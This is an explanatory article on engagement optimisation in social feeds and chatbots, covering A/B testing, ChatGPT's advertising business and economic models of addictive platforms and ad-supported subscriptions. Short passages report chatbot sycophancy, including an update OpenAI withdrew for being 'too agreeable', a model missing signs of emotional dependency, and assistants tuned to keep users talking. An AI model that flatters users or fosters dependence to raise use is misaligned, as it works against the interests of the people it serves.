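# Engagement optimisation and behavioural exploitation in attention platforms and conversational AI

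## What engagement optimisation is, and how platforms and chatbots make money

Engagement optimisation is the practice of designing or training a product to raise measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or days returned. It developed alongside attention platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which are usually free and sell advertisers access to their users' attention. Because these companies earn more when people stay longer, critics say they have a reason to exploit weaknesses in human self-control. Critics now say the same of chatbot companies, comparing their products with social media and often with gambling. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by August 2026, and its maker, OpenAI, was building an advertising business around it. How far these comparisons hold depends partly on what companies measure and who pays them.

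### How a product team raises engagement

A team cannot optimise "a good experience" directly, so it picks a metric it can count, such as minutes per day, messages per session, or retention, which is the share of users who come back after a given period. Someone then proposes a change, such as sending the daily reminder at eight in the evening instead of at noon. The team runs an A/B test, a live experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of the product and compares their behaviour. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the change. The team ships the version that does better on the metric, then tests the next idea.

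Tests with more users can detect smaller effects. Suppose a million people get each version, and a week later 40.0 per cent of the first group are back, against 40.3 per cent of the second. The standard error of that difference, or how much it typically varies by chance, is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. The gap of 0.3 points is more than four times that, so it is almost certainly real. With a thousand people in each group, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap. A large platform can therefore find and keep gains that no designer would notice by eye. Twenty gains of this size, if their effects add up, would raise retention from 40 to 46 per cent.

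This process can cause harm without anyone intending it. The test shows that more people came back when the reminder arrived in the evening, but not whether they came back because it was useful or because they were tired and easily distracted at that hour. The metric rises either way, so the team ships the change. Some teams also track other measures, such as satisfaction surveys or complaint rates, but these protect users only to the extent that teams give them weight when they conflict with the main metric.

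### Feeds and chatbots

A social media feed ranks posts that other people have made. When someone opens the app, software gathers a pool of candidate posts, predicts how this user will respond to each, and combines the predictions using weights that the company has chosen. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × expected watch time + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Posts with the highest scores appear at the top of the feed. Engagement optimisation means tuning the weights and improving the predictions. It is inherently limited because the feed can only show what people have posted.

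A chatbot generates a new reply to each message. Its developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and then trains it further on human judgements. In the standard version, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will approve of or respond to, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. The company can optimise for engagement by A/B testing whole versions of the chatbot, as it would a feed. It can also train the reward model partly on user behaviour, such as whether the user kept talking.

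Optimising a chatbot for users' approval is a problem even when nobody is trying to increase use, because people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges that an update earlier that year made the model "too agreeable", and the company withdrew it.

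A chatbot gives its developer more to adjust than a feed does, such as its tone, its warmth and whether it ends a reply with a question that invites another message. But much of what draws people back to a social network is contact with other people, such as a friend's message or reactions to a photograph, and a chatbot can't offer that. Each reply also uses computing power that the company has to pay for, whereas showing one more post in a feed costs almost nothing.

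Chatbots are also sold for different purposes. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is sold for many tasks, while a companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is sold as a friend, partner or character. OpenAI wrote of its assistant that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". That makes sense for a tool that drafts letters or explains lab results, but less sense for a companion app, whose customers come for the conversation itself. In practice, the two uses overlap. In the same statement, OpenAI gives as a typical use someone who feels stuck and wants help untangling their thoughts, and admits that its 4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. Findings about companion apps do not automatically apply to assistants, but a person can treat an assistant as a companion however it is sold.

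### Who pays

An attention platform operates in a two-sided market, meaning that it serves two groups, users and advertisers, and each group's benefit depends on the other's presence. Advertisers pay to reach users, which lets the platform offer its service for free. The more time users spend on the platform, the more advertising slots it can sell, so the company has a clear reason to optimise for time.

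Under a flat subscription, a company collects the same fee from a customer who sends ten messages a month as from one who sends a thousand, and the thousand cost more to answer. The company needs customers to renew. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI presented this as a strength, reasoning that people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe "for the long haul". That is plausible, but people also renew because they have grown attached to something or cannot face cancelling, and the accounts record the same fee whatever the reason.

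Few subscriptions charge a purely flat fee, and heavy use earns the company money again once it passes the plan's limit. In November 2026 OpenAI fixed a billing mistake that had under-counted use of its new models, and told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40 per cent faster on one of them. Subscribers who rely heavily on that model may have to buy credits or move to a more expensive plan, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*.

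Companion apps often add in-app purchases to a subscription, such as an outfit for the character or a feature that the free version lacks. The seller can offer these in the middle of an emotional exchange, which an ordinary subscription doesn't allow. At the other extreme, a business that builds a language model into its own software pays a usage fee based on how much text the model reads and writes. More use means more revenue for the seller, but the business paying is watching the bill. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and usage-based access for developers as parts of one business, so the company has several incentives. Economists have started to model how these sources of revenue would affect a chatbot's answers.

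### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described advertising as a last resort. *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the company had burned through about $8 billion of cash in a year and was turning to advertising. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan would see labelled ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, while more expensive plans would remain ad-free. Free users could opt out of ads by accepting fewer daily messages. During the test OpenAI showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18, and none near subjects such as health, mental health or politics.

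ChatGPT matches ads to what people type. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. Advertisers can supply hints about the conversations where their product might be relevant, but OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that a hint guarantees nothing. If personalisation is on, the system also uses the user's wider history with ChatGPT. Advertisers pay per view or per valid click.

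On 31 August OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers and availability in more than 40 countries. An annualised rate projects revenue from a recent period over a full year. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* noted at the time that the measure is of little help when revenue fluctuates through the year. In early December Sarah Friar, the finance chief, put the rate at $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday (30 November). It had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion rate is the safer guide to ordinary revenue because it excludes the holiday spike.

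On these figures, advertising would make up about 4 to 6 per cent of OpenAI's total annualised revenue, which was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to anonymous sourcing relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Spread over all of ChatGPT's weekly users, the August figure comes to about a dollar per person per year, though many of them never see an ad, so the revenue per person who does is higher. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year.

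OpenAI has projected $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users, according to Axios's *Scoop: OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). That is about $36 per user per year. Trying to raise revenue from one dollar to $36 per user would give OpenAI strong reasons to want people to return often. The pressure for income is also growing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a reported push to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining new users.

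OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January before the advertising test, lists five principles. The first four are that advertising serves the company's mission, ads do not influence answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, and users control how the company uses their data and can always find a way to avoid ads. The fifth, "Long-term value", includes the promise most relevant here: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The February launch notice kept the heading but left out that sentence, though the omission does not retract the January promise.

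Critics doubt that such promises will last once ads bring in money. Reece (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that once a company earns from ads "it's hard not to optimize for more ads". *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, focuses more on the answers themselves, and proposes independent audits and a strict separation between staff who optimise ads and those who train the model's behaviour.

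The pledge also covers only time spent, not return visits. OpenAI said in 2025 that it does consider whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are an engagement metric too, and may be the one that best suits this kind of advertising, because most ChatGPT campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. Under that pricing, a long conversation about a break-up earns little, while ten minutes spent choosing a hotel may earn a good deal. The company gains most from a user who opens ChatGPT for every decision, so it could keep its pledge on time and still have a reason to encourage habitual use.

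### Exploitation, and three kinds of too much

A design is exploitative, in the sense the critics' argument requires, if it works through a weakness the user would disown and also works against the user's interest. Habit and persuasion are not harmful in themselves. People brush their teeth and check their calendars out of habit, and are glad they do. An ad for hot sauce under a recipe tries to persuade, but the reader can see that it is an ad and choose whether to buy.

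One common weakness is present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards more weight than one's longer-term plans do. A video service that starts the next episode at one in the morning exploits this bias if the viewer had meant to sleep. An exercise app that plays on the fear of breaking a streak also uses a weakness, but it does not exploit a user who wants to be fit and welcomes the push. Dark patterns, designs that steer people into acts they did not intend or would not choose on reflection, are often exploitative in this sense. A typical example is a cancel button hidden four menus deep. Loneliness and grief can also be used this way. OpenAI's *Ad policies* put such states in their own category, "personal vulnerability", alongside serious financial hardship and housing instability.

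The definition leaves out the designer's intent because, as the reminder example shows, an A/B test can find a weakness that nobody was looking for. It is harder to establish what users "would disown". Heavy use does not settle the question, because people also use things heavily when they value them, so a researcher has to find out what users would choose when they are calmer.

Overuse, dependence and behavioural addiction are different kinds of harm. Overuse is use beyond what the person would choose on reflection, as when someone opens an app for five minutes before bed and is annoyed to find they have spent an hour on it. Dependence is reliance on or attachment to a product such that losing it causes distress or leaves the person unable to manage. An office worker who drafts every email with a chatbot and finds during an outage that they cannot write one is dependent, even if they use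 it for only ten minutes a day and don't regret that time. Behavioural addiction is impaired control over an activity that continues despite serious harm, as when a gambler loses the rent money, swears to stop, and gambles again. It has clinical criteria, which most people who call themselves addicted to their phones would not meet.

The evidence comes from very different kinds of research and records. Economists have modelled how a profit-seeking company would behave if it sold attention and, more recently, if it ran a chatbot funded by ads or subscriptions. Psychologists have studied gambling and habit for decades. In field experiments, researchers have paid people to stop or reduce their social media use and recorded what happened. Developers and academics have trained or selected chatbot models for engagement and examined the results, and others have audited finished products to see how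 they keep people talking. Randomised trials compare people assigned to different kinds or amounts of chatbot use. Surveys, usage records and dependence scales cover far more people but make it hard to separate cause from effect. Users' own accounts, lawsuits and settlements can show how badly a single case went, but very little about how common such cases are.

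## Economic theory of platforms that sell attention

Economists had an explanation for free, advertiser-funded services before social media companies became large. A commercial television network pays for programmes, lets anyone watch them and earns its money from advertisers. A games company may sell its console at a loss and earn the money back from the studios that make the games. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) explains both cases with one theory, in which a platform considers each group when setting the other's price. In this theory, a price of zero is a normal business decision and exploits nobody. Later economists changed a few of the assumptions and found conditions under which a company profits by making its service worse.

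### Why users pay nothing

Take a platform that can charge for each view. Let pᵤ be the price a user pays for a view, pₐ the price an advertiser pays to reach that user, and c the platform's cost of serving the view. Rochet and Tirole showed that a monopoly platform earns the most when

pᵤ + pₐ − c = pᵤ ÷ ηᵤ = pₐ ÷ ηₐ

Here the elasticities ηᵤ and ηₐ are the percentages by which each group's demand falls when its own price rises by one per cent. Rearranging the part that concerns users gives pᵤ − (c − pₐ) = pᵤ ÷ ηᵤ. This is the textbook rule for a monopolist's price, except that c − pₐ replaces the cost. If a view costs 1 cent to serve and the advertiser pays 3 cents, losing that view costs the platform 2 cents even when the user pays nothing. The platform therefore has more reason to keep the user's price low when advertisers pay more.

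The economist Mark Armstrong built a companion model, published in 2006 after circulating for some years, in which people pay a fee to join and nothing for each use. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, restate his result. For a monopoly platform it comes to

F = c − b × N + m

F is the fee a user pays to join, c is the cost of serving that user, b is what one more user is worth to each advertiser, and N is the number of advertisers. The last term, m, is the platform's markup, which is larger when few users would leave over a higher fee. Suppose a user costs $2 a month to serve, the markup is $2, and each of 1,000 advertisers gains half a cent a month from one more user. Then b × N is $5 and the best fee is minus $1, so the platform would like to pay people to join. The same rule with the groups swapped gives the advertiser's fee. If users dislike ads, each extra advertiser makes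 the service less attractive to them, and the advertiser's fee rises to cover that.

Platforms seldom lower their fee below zero by paying people to join, because payment attracts people who want the money and ignore the ads. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, pointed out that even if someone could monitor a television set, it would be hard to make sure anyone was watching. The closest thing to a subsidy they could find was the prize that a radio station gives to listeners who phone in.

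Zero prices can arise in an ordinary market. Schmalensee (2011) concluded in *Why is Platform Pricing Generally Highly Skewed?* that they mostly reflect large differences between what the two groups will pay. In the per-view model with linear demand on both sides, the user's price reaches zero once the most any advertiser would pay, minus the cost, is at least twice the most any user would pay.

Competition can push users' prices down further. *Platforms and network effects* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2016) analyses Armstrong's case of two rival platforms, where each user and advertiser picks only one. Each group's fee equals the cost of serving it, plus a margin that depends on how different the platforms are, minus the benefit each of its members brings to the other group. The more valuable users are to advertisers, the harder the platforms compete for them and the less both platforms earn.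 In a variant closer to media markets, users pick one platform while advertisers can buy space on both. Each platform is then the only route to its own users, which gives it monopoly power over advertisers.

A company with no ability to manipulate anyone would still give its service away under these conditions, so a zero price is not evidence of exploitation. But once the fee is zero, a platform can't compete for users by cutting it further, and has to adjust something else, such as the number of ads or the design of the service.

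### Advertising as a price

Anderson and Coate modelled the number of ads. In their model two television networks each show one programme, and a viewer watches at most one of them. The viewer's net benefit from watching is

β − γa − τλ

where β is the value of a programme that suits the viewer perfectly, a is the number of ads, and γ is the annoyance that each ad causes. The last term is the loss from a programme that doesn't quite suit: λ is its distance from the viewer's taste, and τ is how much distance matters. The viewer "pays" γa in annoyance much as they would pay for a ticket, though the network never receives that payment. It collects its money from the advertisers.

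Write p(a) for the price per viewer at which a network can sell a ads, which falls as it sells more, and R(a) = a × p(a) for its revenue per viewer. As long as everyone is watching, viewers and advertisers together do best when p(a) = γ, meaning that the last ad is worth exactly as much to its advertiser as it costs the viewer in annoyance. Two competing networks settle instead where

R′(a) = (γ ÷ τ) × R(a)

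The left side is the extra revenue per viewer from one more ad, and the right side is the revenue the network loses as viewers switch to its rival.

As an invented example, suppose p(a) = 10 − a cents and τ = 20 cents. If each ad causes 2 cents of annoyance, eight ads per programme would be best for everyone together, but the networks show about four. If each ad causes 9 cents of annoyance, one ad would be best, but the networks average about 1.75. The market can therefore supply too few ads as well as too many. It supplies too few partly because networks cut ads to win viewers from each other, and partly because each network limits its ad space to keep its advertising price up. Anderson and Coate remarked that many governments cap advertising on commercial television, but that they knew of none that subsidised it.

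Their basic model assumes that ads inform people about new products and that advertisers capture the whole gain from the resulting sales, but the main conclusions also hold when viewers keep part of that gain. More generally, a network takes viewers' annoyance into account only when it makes someone switch off or change channel, because annoyance that viewers put up with does not reduce its revenue.

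Viewers in this model have some protection, because anything that makes a programme less worth watching also makes people less likely to watch it. The case against attention platforms depends on showing that a design can make the service worse for users while increasing their use of it.

### When more use is worth less

A hypothetical platform has 100 users, who each spend one hour a day on it. The company earns 5 cents in ad revenue per hour of use, and each user gets $1.00 of value a day, after subtracting the value of what else they could have done with the time. A redesign drives away three users. Those who stay now spend 1.25 hours a day each on the platform, but the net value each gets falls to $0.80 a day.

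| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 97 |
| Hours per user per day | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Ad revenue per day | $5.00 | $6.06 |
| Value per user per day | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Total value to users per day | $100.00 | $77.60 |

The company gains $1.06 a day and its users lose $22.40. Of that loss, $19.40 falls on the users who stayed and does not appear in the company's accounts. The three departures do appear there, but the company could lose up to 20 users before the redesign stopped paying for itself.

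In principle, the users could pay the company any sum between $1.06 and $22.40 a day to drop the redesign, and both sides would be better off. Rochet and Tirole explain why such bargains tend to fail, with the example of websites that want to pass their traffic costs on to visitors. When thousands or millions of people are involved, each person's payment may be too small to cover the cost of collecting it.

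The numbers in the table assume that people would spend longer on a service that had become worth less to them. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) explains why they might by separating the value of joining a service from the value of spending one more minute on it. In the model, each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service. The user sees these choices, then decides which platforms to join and how to divide their time. Making a service more addictive lowers its total benefit at any given amount of use, but raises the benefit of the next minute. The user would therefore rather join a less addictive platform, but after joining several, they spend more of their time on the more addictive ones.

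One of the cases that Ichihashi and Kim plot makes this concrete. The user's benefit from one platform is

u = 1 − e^−(a − d)

where a is time spent and d is addictiveness. Each hour also costs the user 0.5 in other things they could have done. If a is in hours, the first d hours of use only bring the user back to zero, and the benefit starts after that. With d = 0 the user stops after about 42 minutes, when another minute is no longer worth its cost, and comes out 0.153 ahead. Raising d to 0.31 makes the user stay for a full hour and come out with nothing. Any higher and they would refuse to join. A monopoly platform that earns money from time, facing a user with plenty of it, picks exactly that level.

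Ichihashi and Kim don't commit to one mechanism that would make their formula apply to real people, but the one they develop first is habit. Past use raises the amount a person needs to get the same satisfaction, so someone who has used the service for a month gets less out of ten minutes than they did at the start and has more reason to carry on to twenty. They assume that a person's far-sighted self decides whether to join and their short-sighted selves decide how long to stay. They also say the model doesn't suit people who can join a service and then use it cautiously.

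### Competition for scarce time

People often expect competition to solve this problem, since an unhappy user can go elsewhere. In Ichihashi and Kim's model it can help or hurt, depending on how much time users have to give. Solving the same case for a user with 30 minutes a day, and again for one with 60, gives these results:

| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness (d) | User's net benefit |
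|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | One | 0 | 0.143 |
| 30 minutes | Two | 0.05 | 0.112 |
| 60 minutes | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | Two | 0.16 | 0.072 |

When the user has only 30 minutes available, a single platform already gets all of that time, so it would gain nothing from an addictive feature. With two platforms, each can take minutes from the other by becoming more addictive. Both do so and still split the time equally, but the user loses more than a fifth of the benefit they had under monopoly. If neither platform were addictive, the extra variety would raise the user's benefit above the monopoly level, to 0.192.

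With 60 minutes available, the result reverses. A single platform raises addictiveness until joining is barely worthwhile. Two platforms can't go that far, because the user could drop one and spend the time on the other. Ichihashi and Kim prove more generally that competition is harmful when time is scarce enough and never harmful when it is plentiful enough. In between, whether competition is harmful depends on the details of the model.

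In the monopoly half of the scarce-time result, a lone platform already has all of the user's time, so it is indifferent between offering a good service and a worse one. The result depends on Ichihashi and Kim's assumption that it picks the good one. They can drop that assumption if addictive features cost money to develop, since no company would pay for features that gained it nothing. When the features are expensive enough, competing platforms spend so much on them that they would all earn more if they could agree on a limit.

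They also consider a "digital curfew", a legal cap on a person's total time across platforms. In the table, cutting a user's time from 60 minutes to 30 raises their benefit whether there is one platform or two, because the companies respond by making their services less addictive. With two platforms, a cap on total time never removes the problem completely, because they still compete for shares of the allowed time, but a separate cap on each platform could. A personal limit doesn't make the services less addictive, because one person's limit gives a company no reason to change a design it offers to everyone.

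In this model, a platform that charges a flat fee gains nothing from longer use, so it sets addictiveness to zero. Users aren't always better off, though, because they now have to pay. In the 30-minute case with two platforms, the user's net benefit would be about 0.095 with fees, compared with 0.112 from the free, slightly addictive versions.

### Two selves and one session length

The companies in Ichihashi and Kim's model harm their users knowingly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company can do similar damage while trying to make its users happy, if it judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare such a company to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take them away.

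The user in this model has a reflective self, who decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self, who reacts to each item. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues without thinking about it. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when the impulsive self loses interest. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it loses interest, after which further items are worth nothing to it. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Every item takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W.

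A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of it. This lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each gives a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for an average of p ÷ (1 − p) items, each of which costs W. Adding the parts together gives

Expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

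Expected length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. With no impulsive self (p = 0), the user looks at 10 items and gains 5. The company can lengthen the session to 14 items in two ways. It can find content that holds the user's real interest for longer, which raises q to about 0.93 and the user's gain to 7. Or it can make each item harder to stop at, which raises p to 0.8 and lowers the gain to 1. A company that measures only session length, including in its A/B tests, can't tell these two changes apart.

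As p rises from 0.8 towards 0.83 in the model, sessions grow to 15 items and the user's gain shrinks to zero. Just beyond that point, the user quits altogether. The company would see one of its most engaged users suddenly delete the app after months of rising use, a pattern many people will recognise. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

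### Better content or a stronger pull

Real design choices rarely change one thing at a time. A funnier video, for example, may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this case by letting value and pull rise together. If each increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.04 to the average value of an item, and the other numbers above stay the same, the user does best at p = 0.5, with sessions of 11 items and a gain of 6, compared with 5 when there is no pull. A company that keeps raising p to lengthen sessions ends up near p = 0.9, with almost 19 items per session and a gain of zero. The early increases did benefit the user, so a company that tested only those would have good evidence that engagement and benefit go together.

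This makes it hard to condemn a feature such as autoplay or infinite scrolling, which loads new posts as the user reaches the bottom of the page, without considering the content it delivers. Autoplay saves a click when someone means to finish a series of lectures, but it mainly adds to the second part of the session when it plays clips that the person stopped enjoying ten minutes ago. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can judge an interface separately from its content.

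Which route a company takes depends partly on cost. Better content usually needs ongoing work from writers, film-makers or the people who maintain the ranking system, while a change to the interface may take a few weeks of engineering. If both add four items to a session and each item carries the same advertising, a company that looks only at advertising revenue will choose the cheaper one. The main advantage of better content is that it gives people a reason to join and stay. Ichihashi and Kim find that when a feature raises both the value of a service and its pull, competition leads companies to supply more of it and users gain. Their pessimistic result depends on features that increase a service's pull at the expense of its value.

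### The reply from revealed preference

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a principle called revealed preference. This principle supports a serious reply to critics of attention platforms. Billions of people use these services voluntarily every day, even though rival apps and other ways to spend an evening are readily available. If people keep choosing a service, the natural conclusion is that it is worth their time.

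Much of this remains true in the models. Kleinberg and colleagues find that if users have no impulsive self, engagement is a reasonable guide to benefit, at least while the company is improving the content. Even users who do have an impulsive self never open an app that they expect to be bad for them overall, and the same is true in Ichihashi and Kim's model. In the invented example, the 97 people who stayed on the platform were right to stay, since each still gets 80 cents a day from it.

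But their choice was between the redesigned service and no service, because the old version, worth $1.00 to each of them, was no longer on offer. Revealed preference can show that people would rather have a platform than lose it without showing that they prefer its current design to a less insistent one. Defenders of social media are often discussing the total value of the service, while critics are discussing the value of the last half hour spent on it.

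Competition will not always give people a calmer platform, even if they want one. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a free platform that makes itself less addictive loses users' time to its rivals, along with the advertising revenue that time brings, even if users like it better. Social networks are also hard to challenge because people go where their friends are. Belleflamme and Peitz attribute much of Facebook's strength to this, and a newcomer with a better design has little to offer a user whose friends are elsewhere.

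There is also a philosophical objection to Kleinberg and colleagues' choice to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The assumption is easy to accept for someone who meant to be asleep by eleven, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and feels they ought to have read a book. That person's regret may come more from other people's ideas of a well-spent evening than from anything they want themselves.

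The critics' models also have a weakness, because they assume what is in dispute. Ichihashi and Kim define addictiveness as something that lowers a service's benefit to users and increases its pull on them, then work out how much of it companies will choose. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that users have an impulsive self and derive the consequences. Neither paper estimates how strong these forces are on any real platform, or shows that a particular feature, such as a notification or an endless feed, is harmful in this way. With p close to zero, the same equations describe a service that people use about as much as they should.

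The models may also understate the harm, because they assume that users have considerable foresight. If the user from the earlier example has W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and a true p of 0.9, each visit leaves them 4 worse off on average, and they would stay away if they knew this. If they believe that p is 0.5, they expect to gain 4 and open the app. Unless they learn from experience, they will keep returning despite the harm, and their visits will look like loyalty. The same applies if opening the app is a reflex, because then the reflective self does not even decide whether to start a session.

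Economists have run field experiments with Facebook and other apps to measure how far people misjudge their own future use and how much they would pay or accept to change it.

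## Economic models of advertising and subscriptions in AI assistants

A chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply, often collects a flat fee, and has no posts by other users to draw on. These differences from attention platforms weaken the link between longer use and higher profit, and sometimes reverse it.

### When an extra hour costs money

Suppose the hypothetical platform from the economic theory is now a chatbot without ads that charges each user $0.50 a day and spends $0.10 on computing for each hour of use. As before, its redesign drives away three of its 100 users and raises everyone else's use from 1 hour a day to 1.25.

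| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 100 | 97 |
| Fees per day | $50.00 | $48.50 |
| Total hours per day | 100 | 121.25 |
| Computing cost per day | $10.00 | $12.12 |
| Profit per day | $40.00 | $36.38 |

The redesign earns the ad-funded platform an extra $1.06 a day but costs the subscription company $3.62. About two-thirds of that is computing for the extra hours, and the rest is lost profit on the three customers who leave. A flat-fee company would make more money if its subscribers used the product less but kept paying. If they all halved their hours, its profit would rise from $40 to $45.

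Computing costs give companies a reason to limit useful conversations as well as pointless ones. A company saves the same money by cutting off a student halfway through a proof as by ending an aimless chat. Subscribers may therefore reach message limits, or get answers from a cheaper model, when they would have liked to use the assistant more.

AI companies seldom publish what a reply costs them, so it is hard to tell how strong this brake is. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, cite an estimate that an AI search costs up to ten times as much as an ordinary one, but the figure is second-hand and dates from 2024. If computing were free, the redesign would cost the company in the example only $1.50 a day. Computing costs depend on how much text the model reads and writes, not on how long the conversation lasts. An hour of short, affectionate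 messages probably costs much less than an hour of programming, so the brake may be weakest in the conversations that worry critics most.

Advertising can remove the company's financial reason to limit use. Suppose the company drops the chatbot's subscription fee and relies on ads, while computing still costs 10 cents per hour of use. If ads bring in 5 cents an hour, the company loses 5 cents on every hour, and the redesign increases the loss. If ads bring in 15 cents an hour, the company keeps 5 cents after computing costs, and the redesign is exactly as profitable as it was for the platform. Cheaper computing and higher ad revenue per hour both push a company towards the second case.

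Chatbots don't carry posts by other users, so someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini may give up a saved history but doesn't leave any friends behind. A chatbot company that makes its product worse should therefore lose customers faster than a social network that did the same.

### Why a subscription company may still want engagement

The subscription company in the example loses money on its redesign because the change drives people away and persuades nobody to stay. A design that made people reluctant to cancel could increase its earnings. At 1.25 hours of use a day, each subscriber brings in 37.5 cents after computing costs, so the redesign would recover the loss if it raised the number of subscribers to 107. The company would also recover the loss if eight of the 97 remaining subscribers upgraded to a plan that earned it another 50 cents a day from each of them.

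Usage can also benefit a company beyond the fees it brings in. The company can use conversations to train later models, where users allow it, and to find where its product fails. Investors also look at user numbers. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was approaching one billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had expected. A month later, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) described growing pressure on the company to justify an $852 billion valuation before going public.

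A company that sells only subscriptions may later sell advertising. Free ChatGPT users cost OpenAI money for years, but they became an audience for advertisers once it introduced ads. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October 2026, and ads were available in 89 countries. A company that charges a flat fee therefore still has reasons to want people to come back, even though it has less reason to want long sessions.

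### How ads can pay for service and raise the price of avoiding them

Most chatbot companies that sell ads also sell subscriptions, and each business affects the other. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a monopoly that offers a menu of plans. For each plan it chooses the quality of the answers, the amount of advertising and the price. Quality here includes how capable the model is, how much computing it spends on an answer and how many messages the user may send. A user's benefit from a plan is

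θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

where q is quality, T is the price, and α is the amount of advertising, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). The share of quality that maximum advertising destroys is δ. Ads might do this by steering a recommendation, or by making people trust the answers less or hold back private details that the assistant needs. How much a user values quality is θ, which runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the population.

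The company's computing cost is q² ÷ 2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Its advertising revenue per user is

λqα + r(α − α² ÷ 2)

The first part grows with the assistant's quality, because an assistant that better understands what the user wants can match ads more closely. The second part does not depend on quality.

The company can't see how much each person values quality, so it has to design its plans so that people sort themselves by their choice. A company that sells only subscriptions therefore gives no useful service to the half of the population who value quality least. A decent cheap plan would bring in a little money from them, but it would also lead higher-paying customers to switch to it unless the company cut its higher prices.

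Advertising changes this calculation. Ads earn money from people who would pay little, and they also make the cheap plan less tempting to everyone else. Solving one of the cases that Ji and colleagues plot, with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15, gives four groups:

| Share of people, from those who value quality least | Ads | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | Maximum | No useful service in either case |
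| Next 42% | Maximum | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some | Worse off |
| Last 15% | None | Worse off |

The second group includes people who had no useful service before and now have some. The third group loses because the company gives them lower quality than it would without advertising. People in the last group never see an ad and get the same service as before, but they pay more. The plans just below theirs have become worse, so they are less likely to downgrade, and the company can charge them more. The customer who values quality most pays about 5 per cent more.

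In this case, users as a whole are about 17 per cent worse off. Ji and colleagues prove that the sum of users' benefit and the company's profit rises across the range of cases they study, so the company gains more than its users lose. That sum excludes advertisers' gains and losses.

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla found some of the behaviour behind this model in four experiments with 1,063 people. Adding one ad-supported plan attracted free users but also led paying subscribers to prefer downgrading. With two such plans, free users still wanted to upgrade, and subscribers were more inclined to keep their current plan. The experiments measured intentions, and people may behave differently when spending their own money.

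### When a limit on advertising helps users

In the model, a cap on advertising makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the company to treat its higher-paying customers well enough to keep them. But the cap also removes some of the revenue that pays for service on the lowest tiers.

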